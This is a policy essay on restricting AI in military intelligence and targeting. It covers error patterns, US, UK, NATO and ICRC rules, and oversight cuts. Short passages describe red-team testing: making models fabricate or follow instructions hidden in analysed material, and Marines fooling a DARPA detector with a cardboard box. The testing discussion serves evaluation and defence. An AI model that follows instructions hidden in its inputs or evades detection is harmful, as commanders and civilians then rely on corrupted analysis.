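Suppose an army assesses 1,000 buildings to find out which are military sites. Human analysts get 80 wrong, spread evenly over every type of building. An AI system gets 50 wrong, and those 50 are all the rural clinics in the group that have a generator and a radio mast, which it mistakes for command posts.

| | Analysts | System |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 buildings | 80 | 50 |
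| Clinics misjudged, out of 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Errors in another district, where 200 of 1,000 buildings are such clinics | 80 | 200 |

The system makes fewer errors than the analysts only where these clinics are less than 8 percent of the buildings, so its better average partly reflects their share in the first district. It will also repeat the mistake wherever the army uses it, perhaps at dozens of clinics before anyone has investigated the first strike. Each of its errors could get civilians bombed, whereas in some of their 80 errors the analysts mistook command posts for houses.

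The lower average error rate should decide the choice when the errors do similar harm, fall on no particular group, and come from cases like those the army will meet next. Sorting vehicles into wheeled and tracked for a map that analysts will correct later is an example. People who depend on a rural clinic can fairly object to the same reasoning, because it makes a wrong assessment of their clinic certain, instead of 8 percent likely, so that buildings elsewhere are safer.

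The decision to delegate should also not rest on average accuracy when a single error could start a war, or when an enemy could exploit a pattern in the errors. An enemy who learned that a system mistakes clinics with masts for military targets could put masts on more clinics and film the bombing.

But a regular error is also easier to fix. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 buildings have both a generator and a mast: the 50 clinics and 50 real command posts. If the army sends those 100 to its analysts and leaves the other 900 to the system, the analysts will misjudge about eight and the system none. The analysts would misjudge about 80 if they handled every building, and the system would misjudge 50, so excluding the system altogether would be a mistake. The army can only divide the work this way after somebody has broken down the results by type of building, because an overall accuracy of 95 percent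 doesn't show where the errors are.

### Rivals that do not abstain

In a January memo, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), set out to accelerate American "military AI dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

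A serious argument against permanent exclusions is that they could make a military too slow. If one side can locate enemy artillery in a minute and the other needs an hour, the slower side will often fire at positions the guns have already left. The Army War College's War Room (2026) predicts that systems that rely on people will perform worse as sensors and autonomous weapons multiply and decisions become faster and more complex. Losing a war to a brutal enemy can also harm civilians far more than targeting errors do.

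Speed is no advantage, however, if the analysis is wrong. Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that each mistaken strike diverts resources from a real target. She cites research in which special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, though better planning could explain both trends. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that good oversight is a strategic advantage, because even a lawful strike can split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people.

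The competition argument also applies to some tasks much more than others. An army that refuses to let software infer the loyalties of a civilian in an occupied town loses almost no military advantage over a rival. A commander may need only minutes to decide whether disrupting the enemy for two days is worth killing six civilians, so automating that decision would save little time. But a country that alone excluded AI from finding mobile artillery could be at a serious disadvantage.

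Rivals might also agree on limited measures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests adapting the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which included hotlines between governments. Such measures would reduce the risk of an accident without requiring either side to trust that the other had given up AI.

### Lists that go out of date

Kane and Chaudhry observe that the military's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. If a government had banned "automatic target recognition" in 2020, defined as image classifiers that label targets, an officer today could still ask a language model about road conditions near a village and be told of "a command post beside the bridge". She would have an automated identification without having run a target-recognition program. Summers similarly argues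 that a state can ban a physical weapon but will find it much harder to regulate a judgment that is part of a process.

A better list would specify which questions people, not software, must settle, such as "Is this man a fighter?" and "Would these deaths be excessive?" Those questions will mean much the same in 2040, whatever software exists by then. Summers wants allied governments to agree on which judgments humans should continue to make before they fully integrate these systems.

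Even this kind of list will need interpretation. An agent that ranks houses by "intelligence interest" may be answering the question about the fighter even though no one asked it. Officials would have to decide such cases as they arise and review the list every few years. The critic's remedy has the same weakness, though, because the next version of a model can make test results out of date.

### Permission that depends on testing

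Critics of permanent exclusions would let AI perform a task once there is enough evidence that it does the task well, with more evidence required when errors could do more harm. If software only suggests which images to open first, a mistake may do little harm, provided that analysts still open the rest. If its findings can contribute to a strike, the army needs to know its error rates for each type of building and person. Where operators cannot intervene, Pfaff would allow a system only if commanders can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

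Kane and Chaudhry describe the tests this would take. Independent testers would compare the software with human analysts on classified operational data and try to make it fabricate answers or follow instructions hidden in the material it analyzes. They would also measure how closely operators check its output at wartime speed, and repeat the tests for every new version. Davidovic proposes similar tests. The results would help commanders answer for relying on the system, as Filler requires them to.

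Showing that a system rarely makes mistakes takes far more evidence than a normal test provides. If it judges 20 clinics without a mistake, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 clinics without a mistake. Both figures assume that the clinics are independent cases and resemble those the army will meet. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that war supplies few such cases.

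An adaptive enemy is a different problem, because he will look for whatever the test left out. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) describes modern war as increasingly a fight with a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". Crootof gives an example of how easily people can defeat such a representation. In a test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, eight Marines got past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

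More photographs of Marines walking normally would not have exposed this weakness. An army needs a hostile team that knows how the system works, can try as often as it likes, and gets rewarded for beating it. The testers should report the team's best trick as well as the average result, since an enemy will repeat any trick that works. The team also has to keep testing the system after the army starts using it, adding new tricks from the battlefield.

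Monitoring can work when somebody checks what the strikes hit. In January 2011, CNA analysts tracking civilian harm in Afghanistan each month noticed that several types of operation were becoming more dangerous for civilians. They told headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates of harm fell again. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but under Hegseth it eliminated the positions, according to Crootof.

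The Pentagon has also lost much of its testing capacity. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025. Congress then authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

A conditional rule therefore limits nothing if the army may use the software when nobody has done the tests. If the army must wait, the rule works as an exclusion until there is evidence, which is much of what defenders of exclusions want.

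### What each side has to concede

Defenders of exclusions must concede that human analysis is not a safe default. If they base a ban on the software's errors, they should lift it once good tests show that the software does less harm than people, because from then on the ban itself causes deaths. They should also accept software that only gives a crew reasons to hold fire, as long as the crew continues to make its own observations.

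Critics of permanent exclusions must concede that a system that makes fewer errors on average can still cause more clinics to be bombed. Their own standard, which requires convincing tests before delegation, also rules out some tasks indefinitely, such as judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, because there is no foreseeable way to get enough real cases. They must also answer the principled objection that accuracy tests cannot establish software's authority to decide that six deaths are acceptable.

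## Limits in United States policy

From October 2024 to June 2026, the United States had written rules on AI in intelligence analysis, most of them conditional. President Biden's White House issued them in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered AI in national security systems (government computer systems used for intelligence, command and similar work). President Trump then revoked Biden's policy, and the replacement rules he ordered do not appear to be public.

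### What agencies could not do with AI

The framework lists nine prohibited uses, six of which affect intelligence analysis.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Exception | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people solely for exercising rights under US law | None | Exclusion |
| Infer religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone | None | Exclusion of one method |
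| Infer a person's emotional state | "A lawful and justified reason" | Conditional limit |
| Estimate casualties or look for civilians before a strike | Rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | Conditional limit |
| Issue reports or analysis based solely on AI output | A sufficient warning to the reader | Conditional limit |
| Remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | None | Human involvement required, AI allowed |

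Both outright exclusions were narrow. The rule against tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights would not have covered a man tracked because he had joined a protest and phoned a militant. It also protected only rights under the Constitution and American law, which foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke. The biometric rule barred software from labelling a man a government opponent based on his face alone, but not based on his face combined with his phone contacts.

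The rule on emotions covered any kind of data, but its exception for lawful and justified reasons could be wide. The framework's example was supporting the health of consenting government staff, and agencies could propose other reasons. An interrogator might argue that detecting a prisoner's fear qualifies.

None of these three rules would clearly have protected the woman in the occupied town. The program that classified her as hostile used no biometric data, and hostility to an occupation is arguably a political attitude rather than an emotion. The case for a permanent exclusion is strongest for inferences of this kind, yet the framework probably allowed them.

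The rule on casualty estimates is better drafted. Software could estimate how many people were inside the four-storey building before a strike only if engineers had tested it rigorously for that use and the trained people responsible for the estimate oversaw it. The rule also covered "identifying the presence of noncombatants", so a unit could not avoid it by calling its software only a detector. The framework set specific conditions for counting civilians, which software may learn to do well, but no entry on its list concerned whether the expected deaths would be excessive. It left that value judgment to the law of war and the chain of command.

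The nuclear rule would have required a human officer in Petrov's role, but software could still have given him a single estimate of the chance of an attack, combining data from several sources.

The framework barred agencies from letting AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, however well the AI performed. It had no equivalent rule for finished intelligence or for labelling someone a terrorist.

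### Analysis written entirely by AI

The framework's list of prohibited uses barred analysis based solely on AI output unless readers were sufficiently warned of this. Its list of "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt with safeguards, included AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence. An agency could therefore let a language model write an assessment and send it to a commander without an analyst reading it, as long as the agency included the warning and followed the safeguards.

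The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's "machine-generated GEOINT" border is the kind of warning the rule required, and it tells readers more than the rule demanded.

The word "solely" left a large gap in the warning requirement. If the LLM agent drafted the assessment of the warehouse and an analyst signed it after ten minutes, the agency could argue that the report no longer rested solely on AI output and needed no warning. The commander would then not be told that the draft had barely been checked. The draft would probably still have counted as high-impact under the framework's general definition, because the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could endanger lives. That classification would have triggered the safeguards but would not have required the warning.

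### Safeguards and waivers

The high-impact list also included classifying people as known or suspected terrorists to inform decisions that could affect their safety or liberty. American forces could therefore have used a system like Lavender under certain conditions.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to show that it suited the task better than the alternatives and document how it might fail. The agency had to abandon the system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Staff had to check the quality of the data, or get a description from the supplier if they could not see the data. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training in how that particular system fails. The agency also had to have a process to counter automation bias, keep monitoring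 the system, and have people review it periodically.

These safeguards come close to what Filler and Davidovic ask for. The comparison with alternatives could have been hard for Maven to pass, since human analysts were better than it at identifying objects in the Army's 2024 evaluations. The Pentagon would have had to justify using Maven for that task by another benefit, such as speed.

Within an agency, only the chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The framework set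 no limit on renewals, so an agency could in principle go without a safeguard indefinitely.

Waivers did not apply to the prohibited uses, so an agency could not waive the testing of software that estimated casualties, or the warning on a report written entirely by AI. But it could waive the testing of the system that wrote the report. A commander could have received a properly labelled assessment from an untested system.

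Outsiders had little power to enforce the framework. Agencies sent their yearly inventories of high-impact uses to the national security adviser. The framework required them to publish the number of waivers but not the reasons for each, and it gave nobody a right to sue. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the safeguards, which were then compulsory for little more than a year before Trump revoked the policy.

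### What Trump revoked and what he ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but Biden's memorandum had called for one, so the framework almost certainly counts as associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

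Trump's memorandum kept some of the earlier aims in general terms. Agencies must still test their AI and make sure it is reliable and controllable. They may not use it to censor free speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A supervisor watching a system's results across a whole town could meet that standard without judging any particular building.

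NSPM-11 drops the earlier specific rules and has no clause on casualty estimates, inferring emotions, biometrics, nuclear decisions or analysis written by AI. It mentions human oversight by name only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

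Now that the nuclear rule is gone, the American promise to keep a human involved in informing the president's nuclear decisions appears to rest mainly on diplomatic statements. These statements do not give agencies the detailed instructions that a binding policy can.

Trump gave officials until September 3 to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and issue a classified annex. Other tasks, including standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks, were due by October 3. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Depending on what officials build, the range could supply some of the evidence that Cummings says nobody can gather without real test facilities.

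The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office must write the governance policy. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* covers that committee as part of cybersecurity governance, so the committee's members may know more about protecting computers than about judging intelligence. Trump also wants the policy to match the rules for AI outside national security as far as appropriate. Civilian agencies do not estimate how many people a bomb will kill, so their rules are unlikely to contain a replacement for the clause on casualty estimates.

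### Whether any rule on AI-written analysis survives

By December 8, more than three months after the deadline, neither the governance policy nor a revised weapons directive appeared to be public. Officials may have finished one or both without publishing them, and the classified annex could contain rules on analysis. Secret rules could bind analysts, but outsiders could not tell whether such rules existed or had been followed.

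NSPM-11 contains no clause keeping the 2024 framework in force until its replacement is ready. It directs agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance appears, which suggests those policies remain in place until then. An agency may therefore still require labels under its own rules. The geospatial agency could keep its border label this way, but its director might be able to drop it without asking the White House.

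Directive 203, the common standard for finished intelligence, does not depend on Biden's memorandum. It applies whether a person or an AI drafts the assessment, so an AI-written report that treats one informant's story as three independent sources would violate it. The directive also requires a description of the quality of the sources. An analyst could reasonably argue that readers cannot judge this quality without knowing that software selected and summarised the reports, but that interpretation is weaker than an explicit duty to label the product.

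The intelligence agencies also have their own AI ethics framework. The 2024 framework encouraged, but did not require, agencies to adopt its practices and those in several other documents where appropriate. Unless an agency's own policy or an unpublished rule prohibits it, the agency may now be able to issue an assessment without telling readers that no person wrote or checked it.

New rules would also need staff to enforce them. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed. Nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had not met for months. This account of the audit is second-hand, but it fits Kane and Chaudhry's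 findings on the Pentagon's cuts to testing.

### Suppliers and "any lawful use"

Companies can also limit how armed forces use their models by writing restrictions into contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to end such restrictions on January 9, 2026. In an order that day, he called for a policy that would make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports.

The law of war does not generally specify whether a person or a program must write the assessment a commander relies on. Relying recklessly on an untested casualty estimate might break the duty of precaution, but using AI to produce the estimate is not in itself unlawful. If the law permits a use and suppliers may not restrict it, only the government's own policy can rule it out. Five months later, Trump revoked the main policy that ruled out such uses.

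NSPM-11 gives the government more power over its AI suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent needs, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

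Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads this as an order to drop any company that tries to restrict the government's use of its AI. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires repeated conduct, and a company that only asked for a restriction during negotiations might not be covered. Retired general Jack Shanahan told Freedberg that the clause clearly came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Freedberg adds that the exceptions could let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client advisory *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), predicts that the memorandum's general principles will become contract requirements.

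There are good reasons for the clause. An army that depends on software to find enemy artillery should not lose it mid-battle because a company's chief executive objects to the war, and elected officials have a better claim than a supplier to decide how the armed forces work. But the clause makes it harder for suppliers to insist on their own limits, such as a ban on issuing unreviewed assessments, and the government has no published rule against issuing them.

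### Why a weapons directive leaves most analysis out

The Pentagon has a policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in 2012. As of March 2026, its most recent update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed vehicles and aircraft.

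The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban them, but they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the automation bias experiments, worked at the Pentagon when it revised the directive. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

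Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But a weapon that can attack without further human intervention does not need an operator's approval for each strike. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI, which could lead to the misplaced blame that Elish describes.

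The warehouse strike shows why the directive does not cover most intelligence analysis. The LLM agent that drafted the false assessment did not control a weapon. Even if the weapon that hit the warehouse was semi-autonomous, the directive would have applied to the weapon but not to the search that produced the assessment.

Maven is a harder case because it helps users choose targets. Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A Maven user selects the target herself, so an attack made with the system's help does not look autonomous, even though the software determined which of thousands of objects she saw.

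CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the problem lies partly in how people read the directive. The directive's definition is based on what a system can do, but people apply it mainly to drones and other munitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. This would close an important gap if future battle management software chose targets and ordered strikes by itself. But an agent that only reported "no civilians present" would still fall outside the definition, because it doesn't select or engage targets.

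Elsewhere, CSIS describes the expanded scope more broadly, as covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include the agent that wrote about the warehouse and perhaps a program that translated one of the five reports. Applying weapons reviews to every such program would be excessive. A separate rule for assessments that can contribute to a strike would be easier to apply than a definition of "weapon" that includes written analysis.

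CSIS wants the directive revised mainly so that the United States can adopt autonomous warfare faster, with proper testing. Senator Ruben Gallego is more concerned that a quick revision might remove safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new directive shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026).

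### Bills in Congress

Congress has already passed some conditional rules. According to LawAI, a group that researches AI law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. The standard could cover language models that write intelligence assessments as well as models that guide weapons. Officials could use it to measure how well a model performs, but they would still have to decide whether they should use the model for a particular task.

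The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on June 10. The draft's sections on autonomous weapons and military AI would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. After a strike like the one in Minab, such records could help investigators establish what the software contributed. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses. This could include cases like the false report about the Chinese ship, if the rules cover chatbots used by analysts and not only systems connected to weapons.

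Another section would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". The study could provide the missing evidence on deskilling if the Pentagon counts intelligence analysis among those skills and tests people without their software.

The committee would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. This standard is appropriate for a classifier that Marines can fool with a cardboard box. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also pairs these safeguards with a call for the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

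The version that the House committee approved in June told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but left more of the details to the department. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

None of the clauses Liang describes would require a person to write an assessment or require AI-written assessments to be labeled. The separate House proposal to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source comes closer, but it concerns target nomination and would not cover most other assessments.

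Both chambers released new versions of the defence bill on December 8, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they still differed. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains an Intelligence Authorization Act. A rule on AI-written analysis would fit naturally there, because it could apply to intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon and would not depend on the definition of a weapon. It would also be harder to remove than Biden's rules, which Trump could end with one sentence in a memorandum, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

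## Limits set by other states, international bodies and AI companies

If Congress wanted to copy an ally's rule on AI-written analysis, the closest model would be the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It requires a label on every product that AI helped to make, but it does not bar AI from any analytic task. Neither do most of the texts that governments have agreed on. The clearest exclusions come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has no power to bind an army, and from AI companies, whose terms apply only to customers who accept them.

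### The British directive

The ministry says in a cover note that it published no list of forbidden systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that an idea might be impossible to carry out ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that developers could find an acceptable way to do it.

This amounts to rejecting permanent exclusions, and it works well against objections about accuracy or testing. It does not answer the objection to letting software decide that six civilian deaths are acceptable, because that objection is about what the system does. The ministry also calls humans "unique moral agents" who keep responsibility for the lawful and ethical use of AI. Someone could argue from that premise that certain judgments must stay with people, but the ministry does not go that far.

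JSP 936 covers intelligence work more directly than the Pentagon's weapons directive does. Its examples include software that identifies objects in surveillance images and tools that help to plan operations. It exempts common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot only when their output carries little risk. The rules therefore do not cover using an assistant to tidy a leave rota, but they probably cover an officer's use of one to draft the assessment of the warehouse.

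The labelling rule is also broader than the one in Biden's framework, which applied only to analysis based "solely" on AI output. The draft that an analyst signed after ten minutes would need a label under the British rule. The ministry followed its rule in the document itself, noting that AI helped to produce the cover page and foreword and that people wrote the rest. But a rule this broad may put the same label on a report whose spelling a program corrected and on one whose main conclusion a program reached. The ministry also makes two recommendations, which staff may set aside. The first is to give whoever owns the risk of the decision more detail, for high-risk products, about how engineers built and checked the AI. The second is to identify other sources, and where they came from, whenever AI advises an operator. At the warehouse, that might have revealed that three of the five reports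 came from a single informant.

When AI replaces an existing method, including human decision-making, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests that developers may need to show it is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or no worse overall. A system that made 50 errors where analysts made 80 would pass this test, even if all 50 errors involved clinics with radio masts. Developers must also analyse their data and models for harmful bias, which could reveal the problem if they break the results down by type of building.

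The riskiest uses need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. Officials rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A program that estimates civilian deaths could therefore get a modest risk rating because an analyst is supposed to check each estimate. If the analyst has only twenty seconds for each check, the real risk is much closer to what it would be with no check.

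The British rules allow a temporary exclusion, because officials must halt a system that presents unacceptable ethical risks until they can manage those risks. The rules also let teams adapt a requirement they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk, and the cover note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point". Outsiders cannot easily judge how officials rate ethical risk, because the toolkit for rating it, in Part 2 of *JSP 936*, is not open to the public.

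### NATO's principles and the voluntary declarations

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all types of AI, including those used for analysis, but only set conditions on their use. Governability, for example, includes the ability of people to switch off a system when it behaves in unintended ways.

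The reliability principle could restrict language models the most. It calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them. Unlike a classifier that labels armoured vehicles in satellite images, a chatbot that analysts may ask about anything has no such use case unless somebody lists the questions and tests the answers. If an American unit had followed this principle before the false report about the Chinese ship, somebody would have had to decide whether identifying a ship's cargo was one of the chatbot's tested uses.

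NATO has since put more emphasis on speed. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable. It also plans more standards and an alliance-wide system for testing AI through a network of affiliated test centres. The strategy does not put any task off limits to AI. NATO (2026) announced that its own version of the Maven Smart System had reached full technical operational capability on June 22.

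The United States proposed a separate set of voluntary commitments, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. According to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the states agree that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command, weigh its risks and benefits, and minimise unintended bias and accidents. These commitments would still allow an army to have software write every assessment its commanders read.

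The first version came closer to covering intelligence analysis. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, it asked states to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, wording that Biden's framework later used. The version states endorsed in November 2023 no longer contained the clause.

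REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain, produced a similar promise. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) describes the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action", which again called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit. China did not sign the blueprint, which is not legally binding.

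The Dutch government also used the first REAIM summit to launch a Global Commission of experts. In its 2025 report, as quoted by Davidovic, the Commission warns that human judgment in decisions about force may erode. It wants people to keep "human moral agency", meaning the capacity to judge right and wrong in context and remain responsible for those judgments. This is a principled reason for limits, though it applies much more to judging whether six deaths would be excessive than to counting the people in the building. But the Commission can only advise, and moral agency is too broad a value for an officer to follow until it is translated into particular tasks.

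*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a paper in the Commission's series, addresses that gap for one task. It examines how decision-support systems affect the "reasonable commander" standard, under which lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. AI complicates that test because the information may be a machine's conclusion. If software reported the four-storey building empty, a lawyer would have to ask whether a reasonable commander would have believed it, and the answer would depend on how much testing of the software the commander knew about.

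### Statements from Morocco and China

Some governments outside the West also express both enthusiasm and caution about military AI. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a submission to the United Nations, Morocco welcomes software that merges satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts. It wants people to verify automated analyses carefully before acting on them, and it leaves the final decision to the officer. This is an approval rule in the terms used for the four-storey building.

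One of Morocco's examples could protect civilians. An officer changes the time of a night assault in a village because software analysing mobile phone data indicates that civilians are probably present.

A more troubling example comes from Moroccan officials, who suggest that AI on drones could help to tell an innocent civilian gathering from a "potentially hostile assembly", so that authorities can defuse a crisis early. The AI would have to infer what ordinary residents intend, which is close to the work with the strongest case for permanently excluding AI. If it labelled a gathering potentially hostile, authorities might send a mediator, but they could also send soldiers.

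China's official statement of November 2025 mostly concerns weapons and does not address most intelligence analysis. Some unofficial discussions cover wider limits. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese author's perspectives on steps the two countries could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such exchanges may prepare an agreement, but they do not commit either government.

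### What the Red Cross would rule out

The ICRC has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, and it has long helped develop the law of war. In April 2025 it set out its views on military AI in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The submission starts from the legal claim that people must determine whether the attacks they plan or carry out are lawful, and that software may inform that decision but must not replace it.

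An annex contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. Most attach conditions, but two would close tasks.

| Recommendation | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Never build these systems into nuclear command and control | Exclusion |
| Never let them produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention | Exclusion |
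| Never make their output the only basis for a legal assessment | Conditional limit |
| Use them only for tasks and settings in which they have passed rigorous testing and review | Conditional limit |
| Consider slowing down on purpose at some points to leave time for thought | Conditional limit |
| Suspend a system when reviews after its use reveal problems | Exclusion until somebody fixes them |

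The ICRC's nuclear recommendation is the strictest, but its scope depends on what counts as command and control. Specialists often include early warning. If it is included, the recommendation would exclude even a program that looks for signs that an alarm is false, which goes further than the arguments about nuclear warning clearly support. If command and control covers only the systems that carry a launch order, the recommendation would not apply to analysis at all.

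The second exclusion, which applies when a machine's recommendation goes straight into a weapon that attacks people on its own, is easier to avoid. An army can do so by putting an officer between the machine and the weapon. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have met that condition. The rule against relying on AI output alone would still apply to them, because the ICRC wants users to cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

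That duty is stronger than the House proposal for a single non-AI source. In the warehouse case, however, it would have required someone to search 3,000 items for the one report that the engines were gone. An analyst cannot do that by hand for every target, so she would probably use search software, which again raises the question of what the software leaves out.

The ICRC says only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain a person and for how long, taking account of the person's age, health and circumstances. On that view, the woman in the occupied town would be entitled to have a person decide before soldiers locked her up. Software could still classify her as hostile beforehand, and the officer deciding her case might see little else in her file.

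The ICRC has kept pressing governments to act. On November 24, 2026, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). That wording is broad enough to include analysis as well as weapons. Six weeks earlier, the ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) called for rules on autonomous weapons, which governments are already negotiating.

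Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, goes further. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. This would stop Lavender's lists and much of what Maven does, but software could still translate intercepts or forecast an enemy's next move.

### Why a weapons text may not reach analysis

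Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their experts work from a "rolling text", a draft they revise as talks proceed. Davidovic quotes a recent version, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons comply with the law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

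Whether that phrase covers the analysis behind a strike depends partly on the weapon. The commander who bombed the warehouse chose the target herself, so the bomb was not an autonomous weapon and the draft would not have applied. Like the Pentagon's weapons directive, it would not have restricted the agent's search of the reports.

If the commander sent an autonomous drone to destroy any tank it found in a ten-kilometre square of farmland, the draft would apply to the drone. He might satisfy it by choosing the square, setting a two-hour limit and confirming that no civilians were there. But if he relied on a program's summary to confirm this, his judgment about the drone would be only as good as an analysis he did not make. The word "context-appropriate" does not clearly require him to check the sources, and many governments accept that people can exercise the required judgment before they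 launch the weapon.

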